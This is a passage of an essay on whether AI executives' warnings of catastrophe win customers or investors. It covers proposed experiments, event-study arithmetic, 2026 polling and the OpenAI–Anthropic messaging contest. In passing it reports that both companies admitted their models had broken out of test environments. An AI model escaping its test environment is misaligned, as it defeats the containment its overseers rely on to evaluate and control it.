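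Warnings of extinction may be a poor way for campaigners to frighten people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, raise concern more readily. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. If they are right, warnings of extinction may also be a weak way to sell software.

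### An experiment on buying and investing

A direct test would have to measure what people do with money. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts of equal length: a real warning from an AI executive, a real promise from the same executive, the same warning attributed to an academic, or a neutral description of the company. Participants would then rate AI's abilities and their trust in the company. They would also choose between a free three-month subscription and $20 in cash, and divide another $20 between a fund of AI shares and a fund of other shares. They could cash in their investments a year later.

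Suppose 20% of people who read the neutral text choose the subscription. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, the researchers would need

2.8² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² = 1,090

people in each group, or about 4,400 in total. The 2.8 comes from adding 1.96, for the usual significance threshold, to 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

If the executive's warning made people think AI was more powerful but only 18% of them chose the subscription, the 95% range for the effect would run from about −5 to +1 percentage points. That would count against the claim that such warnings win customers, because it would rule out all but a tiny benefit. If the promise sold more subscriptions than the warning did, it would be hard to explain why a company that cared only about sales would choose to warn. Comparing the executive's warning with the academic's would show whether the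 speaker's position matters.

Ordinary people with $20 are poor substitutes for the investors who finance OpenAI. In a second experiment, researchers could ask professional investors to rate pitches from imaginary start-ups, adding a paragraph about the dangers of AI to a random half of the pitches. If 300 investors rated ten pitches each, the researchers would have 3,000 ratings and could compare how each investor rated pitches with and without the paragraph. But people may be more reckless, or more cautious, when they aren't investing real money.

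### Event studies

Share prices can show how investors react when real money is at stake. An event study compares what a company's shares did after some news with what they would probably have done without it:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *β* measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and *α* is their usual return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the news.

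In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion has an *α* of 0 and a *β* of 1.5. Its chief executive warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the market rises 1% that day. The company's shares should rise 1.5%, but they rise 4%. The abnormal return is therefore 2.5%, worth $25 billion.

That looks like a very profitable speech, but the shares may often move that much for no obvious reason. If the abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 3%, about 95% of them will fall between −5.9% and +5.9%, so a rise of 2.5% is unremarkable. With 40 separate warnings, the margin of error on the average shrinks to

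1.96 × 3% / √40 = 0.93%,

so an average abnormal return of 2.5% would be strong evidence that investors like warnings. The researchers should choose the 40 days before looking at the prices. They should also do the same for promises, since the companies could have made those instead.

The two companies that matter most are hard to study this way. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic's have traded only since 19 November 2026. Private investors agree on a valuation every few months, and revenue and the models change too much in between for anyone to isolate the effect of a speech. Nvidia and Microsoft have long been public, but warnings usually come from executives at other companies and might affect Nvidia and Microsoft differently than they affect the speaker's own company.

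Companies also tend to issue warnings when they announce products. If Anthropic had been a public company in April and its shares had jumped when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, investors might have been reacting to the danger, the new model or the restricted release. It would help to study warnings made in speeches or interviews on days with no other company news.

Even on a clean date, this method could understate the effect of a warning. Investors who have heard Amodei say similar things for years will already have taken his views into account, so another warning might not move the price even if the first one moved it a lot. A warning about AI may also move the whole stock market, since AI companies make up a large part of it, and subtracting the market return would then remove some of the effect. Comparing the shares with an index that excludes technology companies would reduce this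 second problem.

### The warnings of September 2026

The wave of warnings that followed Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was a kind of natural experiment, a real event that researchers can treat roughly as if they had arranged it. Many people seemed to take the danger seriously. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

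Measuring whether the warnings changed opinion requires polls from both before and after them. The best comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% before the warnings and 53% after them, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. The 2-point fall is small enough to be chance, so the warnings apparently did little to change people's overall view of AI.

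That question may be a bad way to detect fear of extinction, because someone can think AI might kill everybody one day and still find it useful for writing emails. In the same September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even that figure is ambiguous, because people who think extinction is very unlikely may still say they are concerned about it, given how bad it would be.

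YouGov reported that concerns were "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A longer comparison suggests that much of the change is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This fits the focus groups, where the executives' warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. But much else happened in those three years, including a change of president.

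Comparing different pollsters can easily give the opposite result. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from AP-NORC's late September poll. The lower figure is not good evidence that the warnings calmed people down, because the two organisations recruit their respondents differently. In addition, 8% of AP-NORC's respondents said AI was developing too slowly, compared with 2% of YouGov's. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same among Democrats in both polls (77% and 76%), but 14 points lower among Republicans in the second (68% and 54%). Republicans may have been following President Trump, who had opposed a slowdown between the two polls, but the difference between the pollsters could also explain this.

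Even a perfect comparison of answers to the same question before and after September would mix the effects of several causes. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments. Ortutay and Sanders note that company leaders were calling for a slowdown, that Trump was arguing against one because of China, and that data centres had become prominent in the midterm campaigns. A better test would use a poll that was under way on 8 September and compare people interviewed just before Coxon's post with those interviewed just after it, since both groups would have lived through the same summer and campaign. The analysis would still have to account for possible differences between people who answer on the first day and those who answer on the third.

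### Whether warnings earn trust

In September, Quinnipiac found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. If warnings make executives look responsible, as critics think, they have not won the trust of most Americans. Trust might have been even lower without the warnings, but not by much.

People can believe a warning and still distrust the person giving it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) showed respondents a statement by Musk about the dangers of AI. It made an impression on many, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. The poll also presented a prediction that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, using figures Amodei had given the year before. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. The poll had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many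 would have said the same without seeing the prediction.

The public also suspects that AI companies are acting in their own interest, although this doesn't mean people think the companies' leaders exaggerate. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and let them say yes to several reasons. Giving themselves more power and replacing human workers each got a yes from 78%, compared with 71% for scientific and medical advances and 68% for making tasks easier. At least 46% must have said yes to both power and making tasks easier, so many people see mixed motives. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to suspect a desire for power (83% and 75%). In Britain, *UK Compass* found that 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations.

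To find out whether people think the warnings are exaggerated, a pollster would have to ask whether AI leaders overstate the dangers, understate them or describe them accurately. A separate question should cover the benefits, since someone who thinks executives exaggerate the benefits may also think they hide the risks.

### Whether the companies should sound more cheerful

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks may burst into flames, then adding that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. This would be a terrible way to sell trucks, which suggests that the AI companies are hurting themselves too.

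The comparison is imperfect because the abilities that make AI dangerous could also make it useful, whereas catching fire doesn't make a truck better at carrying things. Newport's complaint is that the warnings are wrong and make tens of millions of people anxious, and it doesn't depend on the warnings being bad for business. He argues that companies should stop building AI if they believe the warnings, and that if they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich their shareholders. That accusation assumes that the anxiety makes money. Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary companies, explaining what their products do and justifying the cost.

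One reader replied that fossil fuel companies had known about the dangers of their products and hidden them. Another answered that AI companies were announcing the dangers of theirs for the same purpose, to attract investment. The second reader may be right, but if both hiding a danger and announcing it count as ways to raise money, we need evidence about which one works.

OpenAI tried a more cheerful message in the spring of 2026. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric" but also called the public's fear of AI justified. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was built on "fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite, and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Platformer, whose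 author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that AI executives had helped create the public's dislike of AI. The softer tone was gone by September, when Altman was backing calls for a slowdown.

Both approaches might make sense if they are aimed at different audiences. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that making AI sound immensely powerful, or even dangerous, helps raise money but is "a scary pitch to consumers". A company that sells mainly to businesses could then frighten the public without losing many customers.

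Revenue offers a rough check on Dresser's prediction. In April, Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at $25 billion. By late November, the figures were about $68 billion and $50 billion. They aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts money that it passes on to cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. Dresser thought this inflated Anthropic's April figure by $8 billion. If the same proportion still applies, Anthropic's comparable revenue rose from $22 billion to about $50 billion, so it has caught up with OpenAI. Its reputation for gloom clearly hasn't driven away most of its customers, but they may have chosen it for its models despite its warnings.

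Investors don't obviously pay more for a company with a frightening message, either. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about 22 times its yearly revenue, while OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its yearly revenue. Anthropic has the more frightening message, yet it is slightly cheaper on this measure. If we reduce its revenue as Dresser suggested, its multiple rises to 30 and it becomes more expensive than OpenAI, but its faster growth alone could explain that.

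A company also can't keep its audiences entirely separate. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. If voters get what they want, investors who bought shares because AI sounded powerful may have to wait longer for profits.
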